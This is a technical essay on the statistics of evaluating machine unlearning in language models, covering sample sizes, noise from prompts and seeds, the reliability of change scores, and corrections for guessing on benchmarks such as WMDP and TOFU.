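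These figures are slightly low, because real forgetting adds changed answers on top of the redrawn guesses. If the model loses a third of what it knew, b rises to 0.20 while c stays at 0.15, and detecting the resulting 5-point drop takes about 1,100 questions. The corresponding numbers for 10 and 2 points are about 310 and 6,300. WMDP biology is therefore just large enough to detect that a model like this one has lost a third of its knowledge. All three parts of WMDP together, at 3,668 questions, couldn't reliably detect a 2-point drop. (Showing that no knowledge is left takes a different calculation.)

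Miller's own worked example needs only 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, but it assumes that scores have no prediction noise and that the paired difference has a variance of 1/9. A test that marks single answers right or wrong, with every guess redrawn, needs about 2,600 questions to detect the same difference.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers, and it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out makes sense for detecting slight damage from compression, but it would be a mistake in an unlearning test, because the questions a model always gets right are the most likely to test what it knows.

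### Questions that come in groups

The formulas assume that questions are independent, but often they aren't. Miller's example is a reading test that asks several questions about the same passage, where a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. A clustered standard error corrects for this by accounting for how strongly results within a group are correlated.

Miller calculated both ordinary and clustered standard errors for real Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test; 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages; and 3.05 times on DROP, another reading test. An analyst who ignored the grouping in DROP would treat the score as about three times as precise as it was.

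TOFU has the same structure, with 20 questions about each author. If the changes in score on questions about one author have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the standard error by a factor of about 1.7. The 17-point range for 40 questions would widen to about 29 points. Those 40 questions cover only two authors, far too few to estimate the correlation from the data. Only a larger forget set with more authors would fix this. WMDP may have a milder form of the problem wherever several questions draw on the same research paper.

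### Repeated answers are not new questions

Rerunning a test takes much less work than writing more questions. It reduces prediction noise, but it can't reduce data noise because the questions stay the same.

Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if both models are deterministic, so that reruns always give the same scores, the second isn't reliably better, because a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about five.

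Suppose the model that knew 20% of the answers forgets everything and then answers at random. A researcher runs a 40-question test 100 times before unlearning and 100 times after. Treating the results as 4,000 separate questions gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the drop. The correct figure is about 4.8, because the 40 questions may happen to contain more or fewer of the facts the model used to know, and rerunning the same questions doesn't reduce that variation. Chandrahas's software avoids this mistake by grouping all the answers to each question.

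Rerunning the test still helps when prediction noise is large. Miller considers a simple case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, averaging two answers cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang's measurements suggest that the gain is often substantial. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

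The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model answers. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't make a test more precise, because it mainly replaces prediction noise with data noise, which reruns can't reduce.

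Most unlearning tests are in that position, because the model always gives its top answer. Repeating such a test exactly adds no information, but asking each question with the options in several different orders produces new guesses. If four orders gave four independent guesses, both before and after unlearning, the 95% range for the no-forgetting example on WMDP biology would shrink from 3.0 points either way to 1.5. Where possible, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability that the model gives to the right option. The score then changes only slightly when the model's top answer switches between two nearly tied options.

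### Variation from the prompt

Researchers normally use one prompt format for a whole test. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the prompts of standard benchmarks in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding typos, extra spaces or line breaks, or rephrasing the question. For some models, these changes accounted for up to half of all the variance in whether answers were right. (They ran each version once, so some of that may be ordinary prediction noise.)

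The most affected model was a small one, although weaker models were not always more sensitive. Across six multiple-choice tests, adding extra characters around the prompt lowered the score of Llama-3.1 8B by an average of 21.6 points, compared with 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both figures come from the most harmful variant on each test, so a typical change of format would lower scores less. Paraphrasing made little difference to most of the models.

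Using the same prompt before and after unlearning cancels out any effect the prompt has equally on both models' scores. It doesn't help if unlearning has changed how the model reacts to the prompt's format. Gu and colleagues therefore ask their forget-set questions in several formats, for example with the options labelled with lower-case letters or the names of Greek letters. Averaging the drop over a handful of formats would make it depend less on any one of them.

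More questions don't solve this problem. If a change of wording can change the measured drop by two points, it can still do so on a test with a million questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied evaluations in which one language model judges the output of others. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value less often as the amount of data grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of prompt and judge stayed the same size.

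### Variation from the seed

A significant result in McNemar's test shows that two particular models differ, but not that the unlearning method would produce the same difference again. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and, on one question-answering benchmark, found significant differences more often than expected by chance.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* measured the effects of the training seed and the unlearning seed separately in image classifiers. The researchers trained 75 copies of a network with different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every copy. When they used a method called UNSIR to make the models forget a whole class of images, the variance in accuracy on that class averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model.

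With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is:

variance = (training variance + unlearning variance / J) / I

A single run of UNSIR therefore has a standard deviation of about 7.8 points. Averaging ten runs on one trained model lowers this only to 6.4, and even infinitely many runs would leave 6.2. Averaging one run on each of five trained models lowers it to 3.5. The advantage of adding trained models over adding runs is greatest for a deterministic method, which gives the same result every time from the same starting model. The researchers' corrected version of one such method, selective synaptic dampening, had no variation between runs and a standard deviation of about 21 points between trained models.

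*SUPREME* (2026) found even wider spreads in other image experiments. Across ten seeds, the accuracy gap between the unlearned model and one trained without the forget set had standard deviations of 34 and 38 points in the two worst cases. Each seed also selected a different forget set, which may explain part of the spread.

There is less evidence for language models, and it is more mixed. The training-seeds study included a small test with five versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each taught the TOFU authors with a different seed. After gradient ascent, their results covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes. But the test measured forgetting with a p-value, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 even when there is no real difference between two models, and it used the 40-question forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its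 unlearning experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four seeds. The runs stayed close together for the first few steps and then diverged, so the seed may matter more when unlearning goes on for longer.

By contrast, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* repeated one TOFU comparison with three seeds and reported an improvement about thirty times the seed-to-seed standard deviation. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) ran three unlearning seeds on each of two models and found little spread. It concludes that the results are a property of the method and not of "any single training draw", which goes too far because all three runs on each model started from the same trained parameters. Three runs are also too few to measure spread well, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the observed one.

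How much random variation matters depends on the claim. A developer who says that a particular released model has lost some knowledge needs to test that model, and it doesn't matter how other seeds would have turned out. A paper that recommends an unlearning method is making a claim about future runs, so it needs several runs, preferably from different base models. Repeated runs take little time with a small model. The researchers who studied seeds taught one about TOFU's fictitious authors in about ten minutes. Where only one run exists, the best course is to follow *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026), which reports McNemar's test and paired intervals for its single run and states that these don't measure how much the result would vary with another seed.

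## Are change scores inherently unreliable?

Psychology textbooks have warned since at least 1950 that subtracting one test score from another gives an unreliable number, and many researchers concluded that they shouldn't use such scores at all. In unlearning, the warning applies much more to claims about single facts than to an average drop. If it applied in full, most of the published evidence would be in doubt.

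### True score, error and reliability

The warning comes from classical test theory, which treats every observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over many independent repetitions of the test. The error is the gap between that average and one particular result, which might come from a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep.

Reliability describes a whole population of test-takers. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, give the standard definition:

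reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people and 20% is error.

Now suppose that everyone takes two tests. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the scores, r₁ and r₂ the reliabilities, and r12 the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the errors on the two tests are independent, the reliability of the difference is:

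(s₁²r₁ + s₂²r₂ − 2s₁s₂r12) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂r12)

The numerator is the variance of the true differences, and the denominator is the variance of the observed ones. If both tests have the same spread and the same reliability r, the formula reduces to:

(r − r12) / (1 − r12)

With r = 0.8 and r12 = 0.7, this gives a reliability of 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, so two fairly reliable tests produce a difference score whose variance is two-thirds error. If each test has a variance of 1, the difference has an observed variance of only 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, because subtraction removes most of what the two scores share. The errors don't cancel. Each test contributes 0.2, so error makes up 0.4 of the 0.6. If r12 rose to 0.8, error would make up all of the variance and the reliability would be zero.

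### Cronbach and Furby's case against gain scores

Cronbach and Furby's *How We Should Measure "Change"* (1970) is the best-known criticism of raw gains (the second score minus the first). Their main objection was that random error on the first test also enters the gain, with its sign reversed. A student who does badly on the first test through bad luck will probably seem to improve, while a lucky one will probably seem to get worse. Selecting people by raw gain therefore favours those who started with low scores. This is a form of regression to the mean, and in an unlearning test it can make a lucky guess on the first test look like a forgotten fact.

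Cronbach and Furby listed four purposes for which researchers had used gains or other differences:

- to measure the outcome of an experiment, such as a trial of a teaching method
- to find out what kinds of people learn fastest
- to pick out individuals who have developed unusually, perhaps to give them extra help
- to represent a theoretical concept, such as self-satisfaction, by the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate their ideal self

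They concluded that gain scores serve only one of these purposes well. For experiments, they recommended comparing the groups' final scores. To find out who learns fastest, they recommended predicting the final score from everything known at the start. For theoretical concepts, they saw little reason to expect plain subtraction to weight each part correctly.

Picking out individuals is the exception, but even for that purpose they rejected the raw gain. They preferred to look for people whose estimated final score is well above or below what their starting information predicts, and they warned that luck is hard to rule out as an explanation.

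They were also concerned that the same test may measure different things on two occasions. They discussed Edwin Fleishman's studies of people practising tasks that need physical coordination. Scores in the first few trials tended to correlate with cognitive ability, probably because people were still working out what to do. Later scores correlated more with certain measures of motor ability. The reliability formulas can't detect such a shift, because they require only that both scores use the same numerical scale.

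Unlearning can cause a similar shift. A base model may answer many questions from knowledge, while the unlearned model relies on the length of the options or a preference for certain letters. GradDiff's odd effect on Phi-1.5 may have been such a shift. Cronbach and Furby accepted that measuring a change in test performance can have practical value, but warned against assuming that the change is in one particular attribute.

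### Linked and independent observations

Cronbach and Furby pointed out that errors on the two tests are often correlated, although earlier writers on change had assumed they were independent. They called two scores linked if, for example, they came from the same sitting or the same observer, and independent if the conditions for each were drawn separately. Linked scores usually correlate more highly because they share some errors, and shared errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

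Suppose that linking the two tests in the example raises the observed correlation from 0.70 to 0.75 without changing the true scores. The variance of the true differences is still 0.2, but the variance of the observed differences falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.40. The simple formula would give a reliability of 0.20, because it assumes that the extra correlation comes from more similar true scores.

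Linking two scores doesn't always make their difference more reliable. If researchers measure reading speed and comprehension on the same passage, a reader who hurries may score higher on speed and lower on comprehension, which makes the difference between the two scores noisier.

In an unlearning test, the before and after scores are linked if the evaluator uses the same prompt, option order and software for both. Taking the base model's score from another paper breaks the link. The three published baselines for Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology differ by up to 0.8 points, so a borrowed baseline could shift the measured drop by that much even for this well-studied model. The shift could be larger for a model that is more sensitive to the prompt.

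### The defence of change scores

Later defenders of change scores accepted the algebra but disputed the numbers that textbooks put into it. A short 1983 paper by David Rogosa and John Willett, listed in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, used algebra and a worked example to dispute the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. The simple formula shows that they can be reliable. If r is 0.8 and the two tests are uncorrelated because people change by very different amounts, the difference has a reliability of 0.8, the same as either test. The figure of 0.33 is low because people in that example change by similar amounts.

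Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argued that difference scores look their least reliable under the textbook assumption that both tests have equal spreads and equal reliabilities. Teaching can easily change the spread. If most students start a course knowing almost nothing and then learn at different rates, their final scores will vary much more than their initial ones. In one of the paper's examples, the first test has a reliability of only 0.5 and a tenth of the spread of the second, which has a reliability of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.5 between the true scores, the gain score has a reliability of 0.89, mostly because it is almost the same as the final score.

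They also showed that positively correlated errors raise the reliability of a difference, which is the effect of linking described in different terms. They argued that a score isn't unreliable just because it is a difference, but they didn't claim that gain scores are usually reliable.

A more radical defence of difference scores is that their reliability may not matter. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, pointed out the paradox that a test for an average treatment effect can be most powerful when the difference scores have zero reliability. If a treatment changes everyone by the same amount, true change doesn't vary between people, so the reliability is zero by definition. But a uniform change is also the easiest to detect, because variation in people's responses doesn't obscure it. Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo (1993), in *Reliability of measurement and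 power of significance tests based on differences*, confirmed the paradox with power calculations.

Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while power depends on their sum. Zimmerman and Zumbo constructed two sets of scores with the same total variance. In one set most of the variance was error, and in the other most was true. Their reliabilities were about 0.10 and 0.90, but the power was the same.

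Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, warned against making too much of this paradox. They noted that the reliability of the two original tests does affect power, and that the reliability of a difference can be defined so that it does too. Their most serious objection was that the statistical model behind the paradox rarely suits psychological data.

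Overall (1989), in *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, agreed that noise in the original tests lowers the correlation between before and after scores, and that subtracting gains little unless that correlation is substantial. But Overall rejected the new definition because it counted the treatment effect as true variance, so reliability would depend on which treatments a researcher chose to compare. Humphreys and Drasgow answered in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions* (1989) that a powerful test of differences requires reliable measurement in a controlled experiment, and that the supposed contradiction came from imprecise language.

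By this stage the two sides disagreed more about what "reliability" meant than about how to run an experiment. Both wanted accurate tests and accepted that an average change can be clear even when the difference scores have zero reliability.

Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, went further and questioned whether the traditional concept of reliability is relevant to measuring change. In *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys* (1996), Williams and Zimmerman supported this with an extreme case in which six people all have a true score of 100 and the test measures each to within about a ten-billionth of a point. The test's reliability is zero because the observed scores differ only by those tiny errors.

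The Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* makes the same point with a thermometer. By the psychologists' definition, a thermometer would be more reliable in Chicago, where temperatures vary widely over the year, than in San Diego, where they hardly vary, even though it is equally precise in both places.

### From people to questions

Psychometricians usually study many people, each with a before and an after score. An unlearning experiment usually has one base model and one unlearned model, both tested on a sample of questions, so to apply the theory, each question has to take the place of a person. A question's true score is the share of times the model would answer it correctly over many repetitions with, say, the options in different orders. The reliability of the drop then measures how well the observed changes separate questions on which the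 model really got worse from those on which it didn't.

Consider again the model that knows 20% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Suppose that unlearning removes everything it knew and that it redraws all its guesses. Accuracy falls from 40% to 25% on average. The true drop is 0.75 on each question it used to know, because it will still guess the answer a quarter of the time, and zero on every other question. These true drops have a variance of:

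0.20 × 0.80 × 0.75² = 0.09

Lucky and unlucky guesses add an error variance of 0.15 before unlearning and 0.1875 after. Adding the true variance of 0.09 gives a total of 0.4275. The reliability of the drop on a single question is therefore 0.09/0.4275, or about 0.21, which is very low by the usual standards of psychological testing.

The average drop can be measured precisely even though the reliability is only 0.21. With the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, its standard error is √(0.4275/1,273), or 1.8 points, so a drop of 15 points is about eight standard errors from zero. Adding questions would make the average more precise but would not change the reliability.

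The two measures can differ even more. Suppose a model has learned every answer in a 40-question forget set, as a model can with TOFU's invented authors, and then forgets them all. The true drop is the same on every question, 0.75, so the reliability is zero. But accuracy falls by 75 points on average, with a standard error of about 7 (or somewhat more, since questions about the same author aren't independent), which is about as clear a result as an unlearning experiment could produce.

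For studies that test a single group before and after a treatment, Cronbach and Furby accepted the difference between the two mean scores as the best available estimate of the average true change. Estimating each person's true gain and then averaging would give the same number. Their critique therefore doesn't undermine an average drop in accuracy, although the drop may still have causes other than lost knowledge.

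The defence based on unequal spreads helps little here. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation across questions is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the accuracy. RMU more than halved Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology, but the standard deviation only fell from 0.48 to 0.46.

Humphreys and Drasgow's point about the original tests matters more, because guessing makes a multiple-choice test noisy. Suppose the same model had to write its answers, never guessed correctly, and its answers were always graded correctly. If it forgot everything, its accuracy would fall from 20% to zero, and the change score on each question would have a variance of 0.16. Detecting that drop would take about a fifth as many questions as detecting the 15-point drop on the multiple-choice version.

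### Which facts did the model forget?

Low reliability is a serious problem for claims about individual questions. In the 40% example, about 382 of the 1,273 biology questions would go from right to wrong. The model would have known the answers to only about 191 of these and guessed the rest correctly, so a researcher who published the full list as "facts the model forgot" would be wrong about half of it.

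Noise in the difference scores also makes it harder to tell whether unlearning works better on some kinds of facts, such as those that appeared rarely in training. If researchers correlate the drop on each question with another property of the question, random error in the drops multiplies the correlation by the square root of the drops' reliability. At a reliability of 0.21, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.23, even if they measured the other property perfectly.

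Repeating the test with the options in several orders helps with this. If each order produces an independent guess, averaging over m orders before and after unlearning divides the error variance by m:

| Option orders, before and after | Reliability of the drop on a single question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.73 |

Real models' guesses are partly consistent from one order to the next, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Another option is to test the model at intermediate points in the unlearning run. A 1989 paper by Willett, included in the Harvard list, shows that one or two extra rounds of testing can greatly improve the reliability of measured change in individuals. But a model's score may not fall steadily during unlearning, so the intermediate tests may not measure the same trend. Even a perfectly reliable drop on one question doesn't show whether the model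 could recover the fact.

Averages over groups of questions are safer if the researcher forms the groups without looking at the model's answers. For example, a researcher can compare the average drop on virology questions with the average drop on bacteriology questions if each group is large enough. To test whether rare facts are easier to remove, Cronbach and Furby would advise predicting accuracy after unlearning from both how often each fact appeared in training and how well the base model knew it. A raw drop mixes these together, because accuracy can fall further on facts that the model knew well, and it often knew common facts well. The estimate of how well the model knew each fact should come from repeated testing.

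### Comparing methods on the same base model

Many papers aim to show that one unlearning method works better than another. If both methods start from the same base model and the evaluator uses the same test, the baseline cancels:

drop A − drop B = (base − after A) − (base − after B) = after B − after A

Unlearning researchers can apply each method to an exact copy of the same model, so the method with the larger drop is the one with the lower score after unlearning. Comparing these final scores fits Cronbach and Furby's advice for experiments. Identical copies have no starting differences to adjust for, which puts unlearning researchers in an even better position than psychologists, who can only assign similar people to different treatments at random.

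Error bars on the two drops can mislead when comparing methods, because both drops include the random error in the same base score. Suppose method A removes all the tested knowledge from the 40% model, while method B leaves it able to answer about 5% of the questions without guessing. The expected scores are 25% and 29%. On the biology questions, each drop has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Treating the drops as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference between the methods, so a 4-point gap would not be statistically significant. Comparing the two unlearned models question by question gives the correct standard error of about 1.8 points, which makes the gap significant.

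The cancellation doesn't work if each team measures the base model in its own way. The best solution is to rerun both unlearned models with the same prompts and software.

### Comparing across different base models

When the base models differ, the baseline no longer cancels out. Suppose method A lowers one model's accuracy from 64% to 34%, and method B lowers another's from 40% to 28%. Method A has the larger drop, 30 points against 12, but method B has the lower final score and removed slightly more of the accuracy above chance (25%), 80% against 77%.

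Psychologists know this kind of disagreement as Lord's paradox, after the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Wheeler, in *A Festschrift (blog post) for Lord, his paradox and Novick's prediction*, sets out the two usual analyses as equations. One estimates the effect of a treatment on the change in score. The other estimates its effect on the final score after allowing for the initial score, which it multiplies by a weight γ. Applied to the two models above, the second analysis gives an adjusted difference of:

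(34 − 28) − γ × (64 − 40) = 6 − 24γ

The result favours method A when γ is above 0.25 and method B when γ is below 0.25. It is −18 at γ = 1, which is the difference between the drops, and +6 at γ = 0, which is the difference between the final scores.

Two models are far too few to estimate γ, and even more data wouldn't give one value that fits every method, because γ depends on how well the method works. If a method does nothing, a base model that starts 10 points higher also finishes 10 points higher, so γ is 1. If a method erases all the relevant knowledge, every model finishes near the same score and γ is close to 0. Methods of different strength therefore have different weights. Cronbach and Furby noted that when the weights differ between treatments, the difference in their effects depends on the starting score, so no single figure can describe it.

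Base models also differ in more than their starting scores. A larger model may have seen the facts more often, may store them differently, or may react differently to the same unlearning settings. Cronbach and Furby quoted Lord's conclusion that no logical or statistical procedure can reliably correct for existing differences between groups.

Overall disagreed, and in simulations with a colleague found that simple difference scores reliably tested whether a treatment had changed the existing gap between two groups, while adjusting for the initial score produced too many false effects. But unlearning researchers want to know how well each method worked, and a change in the gap can mislead them. If two methods both erase everything, models that start at 64% and 40% will both fall to about 25%. The gap closes completely, and the drops are 39 and 15 points, even though the methods worked equally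 well. Neither analysis is correct in general. Köhler, Hartig and Naumann (2021), who studied the same choice in research on teaching, identified the assumptions under which each one recovers the true effect.

Applying both methods to both base models avoids the problem, because the methods can then be compared directly on each model. If method A does better on the larger model and method B on the smaller one, the researchers should report both results, since an average would hide that the better choice depends on the model.

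## Does testing only what the model got right exaggerate forgetting?

On a multiple-choice test, measuring forgetting only on the questions the base model got right can produce a large drop in score through luck alone. Excluding the other questions seems sensible because a model can't forget a fact it never knew.

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions. The base model has learned the answers to 200 and guesses at random on the other 800, getting 200 of those right. A researcher keeps only the 400 questions it answered correctly, so the baseline score is 100%. An unlearning run then removes no knowledge but makes the model guess again at random on the questions it hasn't learned. It still gets the 200 learned questions right, but only about 50 of the 200 it had guessed correctly. Its score on the kept questions falls from 100% to about 62.5%.

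The expected score on the full test is unchanged, because the model now correctly answers about 150 of the 600 questions it first got wrong, and these gains offset the losses. The researcher excluded those 600 questions, so the result counts only the losses.

This is regression to the mean. Items picked for an extreme first score tend to score less extremely when measured again. The model got half of the 400 questions right by luck, which doesn't make it any more likely to guess them right on the second test.

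The effect is much smaller for a model that knows more. If it knows 800 of the answers and guesses on the other 200, it gets about 850 right, including 50 lucky guesses. When it guesses again on those 50, it gets about 12 or 13 right, so its score on the kept questions falls only to about 96%.

For a model that knows a share k of the answers to questions with c options, the expected score on the kept questions when it has forgotten nothing is:

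[k + (1 − k)/c²] / [k + (1 − k)/c]

The ratio is the share of questions the model gets right both times divided by the share it gets right the first time.

| Model | Answers known | Score on kept questions with no forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Pure guesser | 0% | 25% |
| Phi-1.5, WMDP cybersecurity | 11% | 50% |
| First example above | 20% | 62.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | 53% | 86% |
| Second example above | 80% | 96% |

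A model that knew nothing at all would fall from 100% to exactly the chance level, which would look like perfect unlearning.

### When the model keeps some of its guesses

These figures hold only if the model redraws every guess independently, but an unlearned model will probably repeat some of its old guesses. If it redraws only 30% of its guesses, the model in the first example loses 45 lucky answers instead of 150, and its score on the kept questions falls to about 89%. About 9% of answers on the full test would then change between right and wrong, roughly the same share as when Kübler and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1 8B. If the model repeats every guess, the score doesn't fall at all.

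The size of the false drop therefore depends on how much the unlearning run changes the model's guesses. A method that changes them a lot will seem to cause more forgetting than one that changes them little, even if neither removes any knowledge.

The effect is smaller when the model has partial knowledge, because a model that has narrowed the options to two will repeat a lucky guess about half the time rather than a quarter. But the effect can be larger than the formula predicts. Some unlearning methods train directly against the recorded right answers, and a lucky guess often comes from a slight preference for one letter, so a small change to the model could make nearly all the lucky guesses wrong. In the first example, the score on the kept questions would then fall to 50% even if the model had forgotten nothing it knew.

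### Selecting questions safely

The problem comes from using the same measurement to choose the questions and to set the baseline. A researcher can instead choose the questions with one set of wordings and option orders, then test the base model again with another set to get the baseline. In the first example, the second test gives a baseline of about 62.5% on the 400 questions. The expected drop after unlearning is then zero if the model forgets nothing, and the score falls to 25% if it forgets everything.

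Selecting questions this way makes the test more sensitive, as long as the baseline comes from new guesses. Complete forgetting lowers the score by 37.5 points on the 400 selected questions but by only 15 on the full 1,000. The first drop is about 17 times the standard error expected when nothing is forgotten, and the second is about 9 times. If the model tends to pick the same option however a question is worded, some of its luck will carry over into the second baseline.

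Another remedy is to keep only questions that the base model answers correctly in several rounds of testing. After two rounds, about 50 of the 800 guessed questions remain, and a model that has forgotten nothing scores 85% on a retest. After four rounds, about three remain and the model scores 99%. Kim and colleagues used their consistency filter only to build forget sets. They measured forgetting on the benchmark's own questions, so the filter couldn't inflate the baseline.

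Requiring repeated correct answers also changes which facts remain in the test. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will get it right in all four rounds only 41% of the time. The remaining questions mostly cover facts the model recalls reliably, and a drop in accuracy on those may not apply to facts it recalled less reliably.

Sorting questions by what the original model knew is less risky when the test isn't multiple choice. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget four topics, among them the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. It divided the questions by whether a judge found that the original model knew the answer, then compared the two groups on negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Lucky answers are rare without options to choose from, and the comparison doesn't reuse the right-or-wrong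 verdicts that sorted the questions. The paper also reports results for both groups, so readers can see whether the questions the model didn't know changed as well.

Analysing every question is the simplest remedy, since it needs no extra runs and leaves the gains in.

### The four-way split

Economics teachers have run into the same problem with students. Walstad and Wagner (2016), in *The disaggregation of value-added test scores to assess learning outcomes*, sorted each pair of answers into one of four types:

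- right before and right after ("retained learning")
- right before and wrong after ("negative learning")
- wrong before and right after ("positive learning")
- wrong both times ("zero learning")

In one study, 3,255 students took a 30-question microeconomics test at the start and end of a college course. The average score rose from 9.39 to 12.77. But of the 9.39 questions that students got right on average at the start, they got 4.35 (46%) wrong at the end. A researcher who retested students only on the questions they had first answered correctly would conclude that the course had wiped out almost half of what they knew.

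Walstad and Wagner interpreted that 46% as knowledge that students had at the start and didn't retain. They argued that a difference score is hard to interpret because it mixes gains with losses, and recommended studying positive learning by itself. This makes sense for a teacher, who would respond differently to a lesson that confused students than to one that taught them nothing. But it means guessing can distort the results, because the gains and losses it produces no longer cancel.

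Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test to the disaggregation*, corrected for guessing by using a standard psychometric model to estimate how often students of very low ability would answer each question correctly. The average was 19%. After the adjustment, the average share of negative learning on the same test fell from 0.15 to 0.05. They concluded that true negative learning is rare and that most of what looked like it was guessing.

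### Estimating the share truly lost

The adjustment also applies to unlearning, with questions in place of students. RW is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, WR the share that go from wrong to right, and WW the share that are wrong both times. The chance of guessing correctly is g, the share of questions whose answers the model knew before unlearning but not after is f, and the share whose answers it knew at neither time is u.

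Only the questions in u can be wrong both times, because the model gets a lost fact right before and a newly learned one right after. Both guesses must fail, so:

WW = u(1 − g)²

An answer can go from right to wrong in two ways. The model may have lost the fact and then guessed badly, or it may never have known the fact and guessed well the first time and badly the second:

RW = f(1 − g) + ug(1 − g)

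Taking u from the first equation and putting it into the second gives:

f = RW/(1 − g) − g × WW/(1 − g)²

With four options and blind guessing, this is f = (4/3)RW − (4/9)WW.

Suppose that the model in the first example loses 100 of its 200 known facts and redraws all its guesses. The expected results are:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 175 | 225 |
| Wrong before | 150 | 450 |

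The formula gives (4/3) × 0.225 − (4/9) × 0.450 = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, which correctly puts the loss at 100 facts. Counting only how many of the 400 answers that were right before are now wrong would put it at 225. Harmon and colleagues, who use the same four-way split for language models, suggest reporting such a figure beside the share of facts the model truly knew before, which is the most it could have forgotten. Here that share is 0.20, so the model lost half its knowledge.

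Swapping WR for RW turns the formula into an estimate of the share newly learned, which is zero in this example. Unlearning shouldn't teach a model the facts it is meant to remove, so an estimate far from zero suggests that the assumptions about guessing are wrong.

Corrections for guessing can easily go wrong. Smith and Wagner assumed that students wouldn't remember their first answers because so much time had passed, but a lightly modified model may repeat many of its earlier guesses. If it forgets nothing and makes fresh guesses on only 30% of the questions it guessed before, 45 answers turn wrong, 45 turn right and 555 stay wrong. The formula then gives an impossible loss of −19% of the test.

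A wrong value for g also distorts the estimated loss. Suppose that shortcuts in the options let the model guess correctly 30% of the time, but a researcher assumes 25%. If the model knows 20% of the answers, forgets none of them and guesses afresh on the rest, the formula still gives a loss of about 5% of the test. Smith and Wagner's own results were sensitive to g. On one question, the adjusted loss was −0.13 with their estimated guessing rate of 29%, but −0.03 with 19%, the lower end of the uncertainty range.

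Smith and White (2021), in *On Guessing*, suggest a way to estimate the guessing rate when it is uncertain. They assume that students never truly lose knowledge, and calculate the guessing rate this implies. For unlearning, it makes more sense to assume the reverse, that the model learns nothing new about the target. The guessing rate is then the share of initially wrong answers that become right, WR/(WR + WW), which is 150/600, or 25%, in the worked example. But if the model repeats most of its guesses, few answers change and the estimate is too low.

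Subtracting the formula for gains from the formula for losses removes the WW terms:

f − share newly learned = (RW − WR)/(1 − g)

The numerator is the ordinary drop on all the questions. If the model learns nothing new, dividing this drop by 0.75 estimates the share of the test it has lost. In the worked example, 0.075/0.75 gives 0.10, the same as the longer formula. In both cases where that formula failed, the drop is zero, so the estimated loss is also zero. The ordinary drop is therefore the safer starting point for measuring overall forgetting, with the four-way split as a check on the guessing assumptions.

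Small tests make the adjusted figure very noisy. Smith and Wagner simulated thousands of classes in which students learned and forgot nothing but guessed afresh each time. When 80 students answered one four-option question and 40% of them knew the answer, the adjusted figure for positive learning exceeded 0.10 in 5% of classes by chance alone. The thresholds for negative learning were almost the same. This mathematics also applies to one model answering 80 questions, so an estimated loss of 0.08 on such a test would be weak evidence of any forgetting.

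### Tuning and stopping on the test score

Selection can also lower the score after unlearning. Researchers usually try several settings or save the model at several points in training, then report one version. If they choose the version with the lowest score on the test questions, that score will tend to be low partly because of unlucky guesses.

Suppose seven settings each leave a model with a true accuracy of 30% on a 144-question test, and its guesses are independent across settings. The lowest of the seven scores will average about 25%, so a model with some knowledge left will appear to have none. On the 1,273 questions of WMDP biology, the lowest score would average about 28%. The effect is smaller if the model repeats many of its guesses across settings.

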